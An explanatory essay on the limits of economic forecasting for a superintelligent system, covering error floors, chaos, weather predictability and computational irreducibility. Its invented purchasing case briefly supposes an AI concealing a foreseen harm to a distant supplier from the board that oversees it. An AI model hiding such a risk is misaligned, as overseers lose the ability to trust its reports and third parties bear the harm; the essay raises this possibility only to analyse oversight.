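# Whether superhuman intelligence could overcome fundamental limits on predicting economies

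## What predicting an economy means, and what counts as a limit

Economic forecasting means saying in advance how an economy, or part of it, will develop, such as how much a country will produce next year, how fast prices will rise, how many people will be out of work, or which firms will fail. Central banks have to set interest rates according to the inflation they forecast, because a change in rates takes a year or two to affect prices. Finance ministries base budgets on forecast tax revenue, and manufacturers order parts for sales they expect to make. These forecasts are often wrong, and economists have long disagreed about how much of the error better data and models could remove and how much no forecaster could avoid.

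Progress in artificial intelligence has made that disagreement more important. A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala uses a definition of this kind from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and asks how far such a system could surpass people at prediction. The definition doesn't settle that question. A system might prove theorems and design drugs far better than any person and still forecast next year's growth about as badly as a good central bank team, if that growth depends on facts that nobody can find out in time.

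### The tasks inside one phrase

"Predicting the economy" covers several different tasks, and success or failure at one is weak evidence about the others. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) criticise both optimists and sceptics for confusing them. Forecasting a film's takings a few days ahead is much easier than naming the next blockbuster months ahead, yet optimists cite success at the first as evidence about the second. Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they conclude from unforeseen financial crises that predictive models are useless.

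Totals are usually easier to predict than individual firms. Predicting totals or averages instead of every individual part is called coarse-graining. Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms of equal size, and a forecaster misses each firm's sales by about 10 per cent, too high as often as too low and independently from firm to firm. Most of the errors cancel, so the forecast of total sales is off by only about 0.3 per cent. The errors stop cancelling when one cause pushes every firm the same way, as a banking crisis does.

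A forecast can also be a single number or a probability distribution. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) forecasts the change in unemployment a year ahead as a set of quantiles, which are levels that the change has a stated chance of staying below. The model captured predictable movements in the upper quantiles, which represent sharp rises. So a forecaster may be able to tell that the risk of a jump in unemployment has grown without knowing whether one will happen.

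The horizon of a forecast is how far ahead it still beats a simple benchmark such as the historical average. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *Forecast content and content horizons for some important macroeconomic time series*, call this the content horizon, beyond which a forecast adds nothing discernible to the long-run mean. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, test for this limit statistically, counting a forecast as useless once the variance of its errors is at least as large as the variance of the quantity itself. They find that forecasts of gross domestic product growth reach the limit at about two quarters, on average across the countries they studied. This result describes forecasts people actually made, and a better forecaster might be able to see further ahead.

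The difficulty of a prediction also depends on how the question is worded. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, point out that it is easier to predict whether somebody will have a child than when. Likewise, it should be easier to predict whether a heavily indebted retailer will fail within five years than to predict the month in which it will fail.

The last distinction is between forecasting what will happen and forecasting what would happen if someone took a stated action, which is called conditional forecasting. Skill at the first does not guarantee skill at the second. Martin and colleagues describe what other researchers had labelled a "peeking strategy", in which a forecaster watches how a film sells on its opening weekend and then predicts its total takings. The prediction is good because early success tends to continue, but it doesn't help a studio decide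 which film to make. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because the action is either taken or not, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. If a forecaster gives four suppliers a 10, 20, 40 and 70 per cent chance of failing within the year, and only the last two fail, the differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squares are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.125. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and anyone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

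A low score can come from easy questions. If one supplier in ten fails each year, and no available fact separates the ones that will fail from the ones that won't, a forecaster who says 10 per cent every time can expect a score of 0.09. Nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on the toss of a fair coin. Both forecasters have done as well as anyone could, and their scores differ because a coin toss is more uncertain than a supplier's failure.

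### The floor and what lies above it

The error floor is the forecast error that the best possible predictor would still make with all obtainable information. A forecaster's error above this floor is reducible error, which better models, data or reasoning could remove.

A forecast's average squared error is exactly the sum of an irreducible part, the floor, and a reducible part. Suppose everything anyone could find out today leaves two outcomes for next year's growth equally likely, 1 per cent and 3 per cent. The best forecast is 2 per cent, which will miss by one point either way, for a squared error of 1. A forecast of 2.5 per cent will miss by 1.5 points or by 0.5, for squared errors of 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. The floor is 1, and the remaining 0.25 is reducible because it equals the square of the half-point gap between this forecast and the best one.

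Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, give the general form:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is everything the forecaster has measured, f(X) is the forecast, m(X) is the average outcome among all cases with the same X, and E is the average over all cases. The first term on the right measures how much outcomes vary among cases that look identical to the forecaster. The second measures how far the forecast is from m(X). The cross term is zero because deviations from m(X) average to zero among cases with the same X.

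Lundberg and colleagues call the first term irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for a given X. Measuring something new may reveal differences between cases that looked identical. Yan and Rahal make this point and reserve the word "aleatoric" for randomness that no measurement could remove. The error floor lies between the two. It can be lower than the irreducible error of any existing data set, since more data may be obtainable, but higher than the aleatoric error, since some facts exist that no predictor will ever obtain. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature, and to which nothing would be uncertain. The floor is zero for that intellect, but this is of little help here because no forecaster, artificial or human, will know all this.

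In an invented example, an overseer (a person or body that must approve, limit or stop what an AI does) makes forecasts with an average squared error of 100. The AI's forecasts have an error of 70, and the floor is 60. The overseer's reducible error is 100 − 60 = 40, and the AI has removed 30 of that, or three quarters. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) uses a ratio of this form, called completeness, which is the reduction in error that a model achieves over a naive rule, divided by the reduction achievable. Here the overseer's forecasts stand in for the naive rule.

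Although the AI achieved three quarters of the possible improvement, total squared error fell by only 30 per cent. The typical size of a miss, the square root of that error, fell from 10 to about 8.4, and perfect use of all obtainable information would bring it only to about 7.7. An AI can therefore be close to the best possible forecaster and still be wrong nearly as often, and nearly as badly, as the people who oversee it.

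### Why a poor record does not show where the floor is

In practice, the overseer can compute the 100 and the 70 from past forecasts, but nobody can observe the floor of 60. If the floor were 20 instead, the AI would have the same record but would have removed only three eighths of the reducible error. As Martin and colleagues note, bad forecasts may come from inadequate data and models or from an inherently unpredictable system, and the two can look alike in the results.

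A record of forecasts can put an upper bound on the floor, but no amount of failure can put a lower bound on it. Leaving aside luck in a short run of forecasts, the AI's 70 proves that the floor is no higher than 70. Before the AI arrived, the overseer's 100 proved only that it was no higher than 100.

Where the same situation recurs often enough, researchers can estimate the lowest prediction error possible with a fixed set of measurements. Fudenberg and colleagues did so for laboratory problems, such as how people value money lotteries. Their method, Table Lookup, predicts the best single value for each exact combination of measured features. With enough repetitions, no model that uses the same features can do better. Cumulative Prospect Theory, a standard model of choice under risk, was 95 per cent complete despite a mean squared error of 67.38. The best model they tested of how people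 try to imitate random sequences was only 24 per cent complete. Raw error alone would not show how close either model came to the lowest possible error. But Table Lookup needs far more observations than there are distinct situations. A national economy has a few hundred quarters of good data, and no two quarters are alike.

Simulation offers a partial way round the shortage. Martin and colleagues built an artificial network resembling Twitter and released the same post from the same user 1,000 times, so that any variation in how far it spread was due to chance. With perfect knowledge of the starting conditions, and all posts equally infectious, a predictor could explain about 93 per cent of the variance in spread at realistic settings. When infectiousness varied by 15 per cent from post to post, the figure dropped to 60 per cent, even though the predictor still knew every post's infectiousness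 exactly. These are true limits on prediction within the model. Whether they hold for the real network depends on how well the model copies it, and Martin and colleagues describe the model as a dramatic simplification.

Yan and Rahal conclude that it is impossible to know whether forecasters have reached the highest possible accuracy. They are right that track records cannot show this, but theory might. A proof that no method can predict systems of a certain kind would apply to every predictor. Someone would then have to show that real economies are systems of that kind, and that their unpredictable part is large enough to matter.

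### Limits for everyone and limits for now

More money or ingenuity would overcome most of the obstacles forecasters face today. Statistical offices publish output figures late and revise them for years. Models leave out the links between firms, and computers are not powerful enough to run models that include them. A future predictor with better tools would not face these limits, though forecasters today can't easily tell them from permanent ones.

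Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study, after hundreds of researchers had tried to predict the children's later lives from its data. One boy, Charles, reported a grade average of 1.75 at age 15, while the best algorithm had predicted 3.15. He had spent that term attending online school in the basement, often playing video games. Lundberg and colleagues sort the causes of such errors into three useful categories: events after the measurements stop, facts that could have been recorded but were not, and facts recorded too coarsely. In an economy, these might be a factory fire next spring, an order book that no statistician collects, and a bank's loans reported only in broad classes.

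The order book and the loans are clearly limits for now. The fire is harder to classify. If it started in faulty wiring that an inspector could have found, a better-informed predictor would have given it a higher probability, so part of the surprise was reducible. An event belongs to the floor only to the extent that no obtainable sign of it existed when the forecast was due.

### The case for a cap, and the claim against it

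Four arguments aim to show that part of the error is permanent. First, in some systems a tiny mistake about today's state grows until the forecast is useless, and forecasting further ahead requires far more precise measurement. Second, some processes may have no shortcut, so a forecaster would have to compute every step, simulating the whole economy faster than the real one runs. Third, many of the facts that matter, such as people's costs, tastes and plans, are private information that they may have reason to hide. Fourth, people react to forecasts, so a prediction can change the outcome it predicts, which is called performative prediction. For example, a published warning that a bank will fail may start the run that causes it to fail.

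The opposing claim is that present forecasters' errors are still far above the lowest achievable level, and that far better models and data would remove most of the difference. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but replies that they don't imply humans are close to them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, at least in some fields, forecasting has a high irreducible error and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, responds with the example of protein structure prediction. It reports that human methods stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy and that the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. This is a good reason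 not to infer the minimum possible error from human performance, but it doesn't show that the irreducible error in economic forecasting is low, because an economy, unlike a protein, can change in response to a published prediction.

Results so far fit either view. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose scores on a standard test were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people who consistently beat their peers at prediction. The tie could mean that both have reached the lowest achievable error, or that the AI is still improving and has only matched humans so far. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) acknowledges that the predictability of social systems has a ceiling, but says "we do not yet know where that ceiling lies in the real world".

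### An invented case

In a hypothetical example, an AI runs purchasing for a large manufacturer. It proposes replacing a supplier of metal parts and tells the manufacturer's purchasing board, which oversees it, that the change will barely affect firms elsewhere. Harm to those firms would be a side effect, meaning a consequence that was not part of the action's purpose.

The AI's statement is a conditional forecast about individual firms, which is about as hard as economic prediction gets. It is also vague. The total effect on the economy could be far too small to measure even if a foundry that sold half its output to the dropped supplier fails. The board could later score the forecast if it gave the probability of a specific event, such as a 2 per cent chance that the change forces any firm with more than fifty employees to close within a year. The AI may have an excellent record on steel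 prices, but that would be only weak evidence that it can answer this question well.

Suppose the board agrees, and the foundry shuts in the spring. The board cannot tell from the closure alone whether the AI reasoned badly, honestly reported a small probability of something that then happened, or detected the danger and concealed it. It also cannot tell whether the foundry would have shut even if the board had not agreed.

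## Chaos and the growth of small errors

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes, even though both follow the same fixed rules with no randomness. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. A forecaster who knew the rules perfectly would still go wrong, because nobody can measure the present exactly and small measurement errors keep growing. If economies behave this way, errors would grow in a superintelligence's forecasts too.

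### The horizon formula

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast the gap grows. If a forecaster starts with an error of δ₀, the error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

When λ is positive, errors double every (ln 2)/λ units of time. When it is negative, they shrink, and the starting point soon stops mattering. The formula holds only while the error is small, since no error can grow larger than the full range of the system's behaviour.

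Suppose a forecast stays useful until its error reaches a tolerated size Δ. Setting δ₀ e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If errors in an economic forecast doubled every quarter, a growth forecast that started with an error of 0.25 percentage points would be off by one point after two quarters. A forecaster who could tolerate an error of at most one point could therefore forecast two quarters ahead. Measuring the present a thousand times more precisely would add about ten quarters, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would add only about ten more.

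That is a small gain for so much added precision. Still, the first improvement extends the horizon from two quarters to twelve, and Breitung and Knüppel found that real forecasts of output growth stop being useful at about two quarters. A central bank would benefit greatly from being able to forecast three years ahead.

The example assumes a perfect model. *HealDA* (2026), a paper on AI weather forecasting, writes the growth rate as λ + δλ, where δλ is the extra growth caused by flaws in the model. If a flawed model made errors double about every six weeks instead of every quarter, the horizon would halve, and the thousandfold improvement in measurement would add five quarters instead of ten. A better model therefore multiplies the horizon, while better measurement only adds to it. But even a perfect model can't reduce λ, which is a property of the system itself.

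### The argument that chaos caps any intelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the AI futures research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue against the assumption that enough intelligence could predict almost anything. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited thinking ability, memory and computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics. Any limit they prove for it therefore also applies to every weaker system. They argue that some tasks have a "low ceiling", meaning that even this superintelligence could not do them well.

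Pinball is a standard example of how small errors grow. In a calculation published by AI Impacts, a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, and the player tries to keep it there as long as possible. Let R be the radius of a disk, L the smallest gap between two disks, and b the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of the next disk it hits. The ball strikes that disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. Two paths that differ by a small distance db strike at angles that differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball leaves at the angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference in direction to 2dθ. When the two paths reach the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart, which equals (2L/R) × db/cos θ. Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the gap between the paths by at least 2L/R.

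With disks 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres apart, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by 5, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², about 244 million. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 centimetres, so a ball aimed at the centre of a disk might miss it. Placing the ball more precisely would not help, because quantum mechanics would then make its speed less certain.

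By the same formula, a player who could place the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre would lose track of it after about six bounces. Atomic precision, which is ten thousand times finer, extends this to twelve. A superintelligence at this limit could therefore predict twice as far ahead as that player, but the calculation does not show how close human players come to either figure.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) discusses a claim by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that chaos reduces the benefit of each further gain in intelligence but does not eliminate it. It also doubts that people with narrow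 AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

### What stays predictable

Chaos makes the exact path of a system unpredictable, but its averages often remain predictable. For example, we can predict that next July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a given day. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) applies this idea by training an AI model to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the weather, two weeks to two months ahead. The model performed about as well overall as the leading European physics-based system and beat it on several measures in weeks five and six.

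Heninger and Johnson accept that averages can stay predictable but describe two situations in which they don't. The chaos may be non-stationary, so that the averages themselves drift unpredictably, or multistable, so that the system can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. An economy that could either recover from a banking panic or sink into a long depression would be multistable. A small error about the condition of one bank might then lead a forecaster to use the wrong average, and averaging over thousands of firms would not correct the mistake.

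Many useful skills also don't depend on predicting the chaotic part. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that reliably returns it, which keeps it away from the disks. A manufacturer can hold three months' stock of a metal whose price it cannot forecast. Someone who can act on a system may need much less prediction, because they can steer the system or insure against what it does. An overseer who has asked an AI how an action will affect firms elsewhere has fewer such options, because the answer is itself a prediction.

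### The measured case: weather

Forecasters know more about error growth in the atmosphere than in any economy. According to *HealDA*, weather forecast errors roughly double every day. The commonly cited limit of about two weeks dates to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. Later estimates have changed the limit only modestly. By one estimate, a tenfold cut in today's starting errors would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other estimates come from using a simulation to predict a slightly altered copy of itself, which removes all model error. They put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

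These limits may be stricter than the horizon formula implies. With a constant λ, better measurements could extend the horizon indefinitely, though more and more slowly. But Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that smaller errors grow faster in the atmosphere, because small eddies change more quickly than large storms. For example, if the last tenfold growth of an error takes six days, and each earlier one takes half as long as the one after it, the total stays below twelve days however small the initial error is. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and it would set a limit that better measurements could not extend.

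Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, from a standard estimate of the state of the atmosphere and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They used the mismatch to calculate how to adjust the starting conditions so that the forecast would fit better, and repeated this many times over longer and longer periods. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 per cent less error at ten days, and each had at least 77 per cent less. In 61 cases fitted over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

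The 86 per cent refers to squared error, so the typical error fell by about 63 per cent. That is still a large improvement, but nobody could achieve it in a real forecast, because the method needs the following weeks of weather as an input. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting conditions exist. A forecaster could apply in advance any part of the adjustment that is the same in every case, but adding the average adjustment to the usual starting conditions reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent.

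Precision is another obstacle. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, was not precise enough for fits longer than 14 days. The 32-day fits needed 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen. Satellites and weather stations measure wind and temperature far less precisely than that.

It is also unclear whether the adjusted starting conditions are closer to the truth, because an adjustment that cancels GraphCast's own flaws would improve its forecasts too. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, its forecasts improved by at most 21 per cent, on the fourth day, when GraphCast's improved by 62 per cent.

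Their follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes this doubt more serious. Vonich and Hakim left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, using about 90,000 extra parameters, a quarter of one per cent of the model's size. The error at ten days again fell by 86 per cent. If correcting the starting conditions and correcting the model work equally well, we cannot tell from the improvement which of them was wrong. They then kept a change to the starting conditions only if it helped both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's average improvement from the new starting conditions fell from 79 per cent to 31, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21. Vonich and Hakim now say that possible overfitting, in which adjustments fit chance features of one period of weather, "raises uncertainty about our earlier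 interpretation" of the 30-day result.

GraphCast also seems to lack the mechanism that is supposed to set the limit, which is the rapid early growth of very small errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent AI weather models fail to reproduce this growth. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the failure to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They trained identical networks on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on the full data, and its errors grew about eight times more slowly. The version of Pangu-Weather with one-day steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days, against 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps. Some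 of that difference may arise because the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a little error at each.

These experiments support the reply about averages, because a model that ignored the details predicted the large patterns better. They also show that GraphCast is poorly suited to testing whether tiny errors limit forecasts of the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim argued in 2025 that small errors might have little effect on large patterns, because their forecasts matched real weather and not just another run of the model. That argument depends on the 30-day result, which they now doubt.

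AI has so far improved real weather forecasts only within the old limit of about two weeks. AI weather models now beat the best physics-based ones on many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, describe them as excelling up to about 15 days. When the researchers ran nine leading models for a simulated year, some became unstable, some drifted and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

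### Whether economies are chaotic

Economists have known for decades that simple economic models can produce chaos. Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, studied a market in which producers, such as farmers, must decide how much to supply before they know the price. A farmer can assume for free that last year's price will return, or buy an accurate forecast. If most farmers rely on last year's price, a high price leads to a glut, the glut to a low price, and the low price to a shortage, and the price swings more widely each time. The swings make relying on last year's price costly, so farmers start buying forecasts and the price settles down. Once the price is steady, last year's price works just as well as a forecast, so farmers stop buying forecasts and the swings return. If farmers switch quickly enough to whichever method has recently earned more, the price becomes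 chaotic and never settles into a repeating cycle.

This result holds only if accurate forecasts cost money. If an AI supplied them for free, the farmers in the model would have no reason to stop using them, and this source of chaos would disappear.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, looked for chaos in competition more generally. They simulated two players who repeatedly chose among 50 possible moves with randomly drawn payoffs. Each player learned to choose a move more often if it would have done well against the opponent's recent play. When one player's gain was the other's loss and memories were short, the players usually settled into fixed strategies. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, they often never settled, and their strategies changed chaotically in a space of up to 98 dimensions. In these chaotic cases,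 payoffs alternated between large swings and calm, much as prices do in financial markets.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) later found that complex behaviour becomes more likely as the number of players increases, and an economy has millions of them. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even with two players and two moves each, but acknowledged that critics might fairly ask whether real people learn this way. Galla and Farmer say that values estimated from laboratory experiments put real players near or inside the chaotic region, though most of those experiments involved only a few moves.

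Galla and Farmer also suggest that when chaos has this many dimensions, no learning method can predict it from past data, because a forecaster would have to find earlier moments that closely resembled the present, and in so large a space there are almost none. Weather forecasting gives reason to doubt this argument. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, yet AI models do it well with about 40 years. They think the estimate failed partly because it assumed a search for close matches, whereas a neural network learns a general rule for how one state leads to the next. Weather is easier to learn in one respect, because the atmosphere obeys the same physics every year, while people's habits and laws change.

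Economists have tested whether real economies are chaotic using data on output, money and asset prices. A common tool is the BDS test, named after William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman. It checks whether stretches of a series resemble one another more often than they would if every value were an independent draw. For example, if two single values lie close together 30 per cent of the time, two pairs of successive values should match 9 per cent of the time if the values are independent, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If pairs match 15 per cent of the time, the series has some structure. That structure need not be chaos, because a purely random process in which calm months follow calm months and turbulent months follow turbulent ones would also produce extra matches.

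Economists' tests for nonlinearity and chaos gave conflicting results. *Robustness of nonlinearity and chaos tests to measurement error* (Barnett, Gallant and colleagues, 1995) examined how far the results depended on noise in the data, the method of inference and the length of the series. *A Single-Blind Controlled Competition Among Tests for Nonlinearity and Chaos* (Barnett, Gallant and colleagues, 1997) compared five highly regarded tests on data whose origin the testers did not know. The tests and their results were still in dispute when *Martingales, Nonlinearity, and Chaos* (Barnett and Serletis, 1998) reviewed the evidence on asset prices.

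Economic data are poorly suited to detecting chaos. To see it directly, a researcher must find two moments when the economy was in almost the same state and check whether it then took different paths. With 300 quarters of data on one variable, the nearest match to any moment will typically be about a three-hundredth of the variable's range away. If the state of the economy depends on ten independent variables, the same rule of thumb gives a nearest match more than half the range away on each. Reducing that distance to a tenth of the range would take about ten billion quarters of data. Measurement error adds to the problem, because a researcher can't see a gap of a hundredth of a point double when the published figures are off by half a point.

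Random shocks can produce a short forecast horizon by themselves, so a short horizon does not prove chaos either. Suppose any departure of growth from its average halves each quarter, while a new, unforeseeable shock arrives every quarter. Errors about the present shrink in this economy, so λ is negative. Yet even with exact knowledge of today's growth, the variance of the forecast error is 75 per cent of the variance of growth after one quarter, 94 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. This horizon is about the same as that of the real forecasts Breitung and Knüppel studied. Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately added ten quarters to the horizon in the chaotic economy where errors doubled every quarter, but it would add none here. A superintelligence could improve on the forecast only by finding signs of the shocks before they arrived.

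## Whether an economy can be computed faster than it runs

Suppose a forecaster knew the exact state of an economy today and every rule by which it changes, leaving no measurement error to grow. The forecaster would still have to calculate what those rules produce, and for some processes there may be no method that reaches the result in fewer steps than the process itself takes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible. He suggests that they are common in nature and explain why scientists find complex systems so hard to predict.

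### What Wolfram's automata show

Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells that all update at once. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. If the row starts with a single black cell, then after two steps the only black cells are two places to the left and right of the start. After four steps they are four places away, and the pattern holds for every power of two. So we can predict that after 1,024 steps the only black cells will be 1,024 places to either side of the start. Working this out row by row would take more than a million cell updates.

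Under rule 30, a cell turns black if its left neighbour is black, or if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, but not if both conditions hold. A single black cell then grows into a pattern that looks random, and nobody has found a shortcut for computing its 1,024th row.

That doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, gave Wolfram's idea a precise definition. They call an automaton irreducible if every program that can find any row on request must, along the way, produce data from which it could quickly recover each earlier row. Requiring the program to produce the earlier rows themselves would be too strict, because a program might calculate a slightly altered version of each row and correct only the last. They prove that no program can calculate the rows of an irreducible automaton faster than step-by-step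 calculation by more than a constant factor. They say it is an open problem whether rule 30 or any other specific example meets the definition.

Mathematicians know more about rule 110. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. So no general method can answer certain questions about its unlimited future, such as whether a given row will ever settle down. But economic forecasts are for specific dates, and anyone can answer a question about a specific row, such as row 1,024, by calculating the rows up to it. Zwirn and Delahaye also show that no method can greatly speed up a universal machine on all its tasks, since some tasks provably need a minimum amount of time. Many tasks could still have shortcuts, and forecasting an economy might be one of those tasks.

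### Fewer steps or faster steps

Irreducibility limits how few steps a calculation can take, but a faster computer can carry out the same steps in less time. Weather services simulate the atmosphere step by step and finish days before the weather arrives.

Whether an economy can be computed faster than it runs depends heavily on how much detail the forecaster can leave out. Suppose eight billion people each make 1,000 economic decisions a day, and a computer needs a million operations to simulate one decision. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer, would simulate a day of the world economy in eight seconds and a year in about 50 minutes. If each decision took 10¹⁵ operations, because the details of people's thinking mattered, simulating a single day would take about 250 years.

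### Predicting blocks instead of cells

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for detail that a forecaster could leave out of Wolfram's 256 automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and searched for a new rule that would predict the blocks exactly. With blocks of three cells, for any starting row, running the original automaton for three steps and then grouping had to give the same row as grouping first and running the new rule for one step. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

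Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Each stretch of black blocks therefore loses one block at each end per step. We can predict that a stretch of nine black blocks will be gone after five coarse steps, or 15 steps of the original, without calculating the pattern in between.

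Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, however, and rule 30 is among the 16 rules for which the search failed. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 known to be universal, and its one simple coarse version is trivial. The five-cell pattern white-black-white-black-white can appear in the starting row but never afterwards, so a forecaster can predict its absence. A later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has a better example. Israeli and Goldenfeld took a universal automaton with 14 colours, filled in the parts of its rule that its designers had left open, and found a coarse version in which every cell keeps its colour. This version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything more complicated.

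The physicist Didier Sornette draws on this work in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics* (2008) to argue that nearly all sciences predict coarse quantities, so irreducibility hardly matters in practice. The molecules of air in an office follow chaotic paths, yet the gas law pV = nRT gives the air's pressure from its volume, temperature and amount. He expects the same approach to work for recessions and financial crashes. He later wrote in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the relevant variables. *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), a philosophical analysis, likewise concludes that irreducibility rules out only predictions of the highest precision.

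Sornette is right that totals can be predictable when their parts are not, but he overstates the evidence. He describes rule 110 as becoming a much simpler, predictable system, but the simpler version predicts only that one pattern will be missing. He also says mathematicians have proved that most complex systems are irreducible. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, base that claim on a theorem that most data series have no description shorter than themselves. Wolfram, in notes published by Wolfram Science, calls such incompressibility "rather different" from irreducibility. Rule 30's pattern is highly compressible because a one-line rule generates all of it, even if there is no shortcut to computing it. Conversely, a record of a million coin tosses is incompressible, but a computer that stores it can look up the last toss at once.

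The gas law does not show that economies have similar laws. Growth in national output is already an aggregate, but the forecasts of it that Breitung and Knüppel studied were not informative beyond about two quarters ahead.

### The effect on one distant firm

Coarse-graining discards the kind of detail a purchasing board would need to predict whether dropping a supplier will close a foundry elsewhere. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells in a starting row of the cellular automaton rule 146 without changing the coarse-grained row. The effects spread without limit, but the coarse forecast was still correct because it left them out. Similarly, a forecast of total metal output could be right whether or not the foundry survives.

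A coarse forecast is sometimes enough to predict an individual case. If a block in rule 146 will be black, all three of its cells will be black, just as every foundry closes if the whole industry does. If the block will be white, we can infer only that at least one cell will be white. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found changes whose effects die out within a few steps. If the effects of dropping the supplier die out before they reach most distant firms, the AI can correctly predict, without simulating those firms in detail, that they will be unaffected. It needs to know who buys from whom to identify those firms.

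The board also can't choose any grouping it likes. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that an automaton often has several valid coarse descriptions, but an observer can only choose among those. There may be no exact coarse rule for predicting whether any firm with more than fifty employees will close. But the board asked only for a probability, and a model that is far from exact may still estimate one well. The automaton results concern exact prediction, so they don't show whether a good estimate is possible.

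### Skipping ahead to the equilibrium

Economists often calculate an economy's equilibrium, the state in which it should come to rest, instead of following the economy step by step. In a Nash equilibrium of a game, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a competitive equilibrium, as *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) defines it for markets with firms, consumers buy what suits them best at the going prices, firms produce the amounts that are best for them, and supply equals demand. If economies reached equilibrium quickly, calculating it would let forecasters skip the steps in between.

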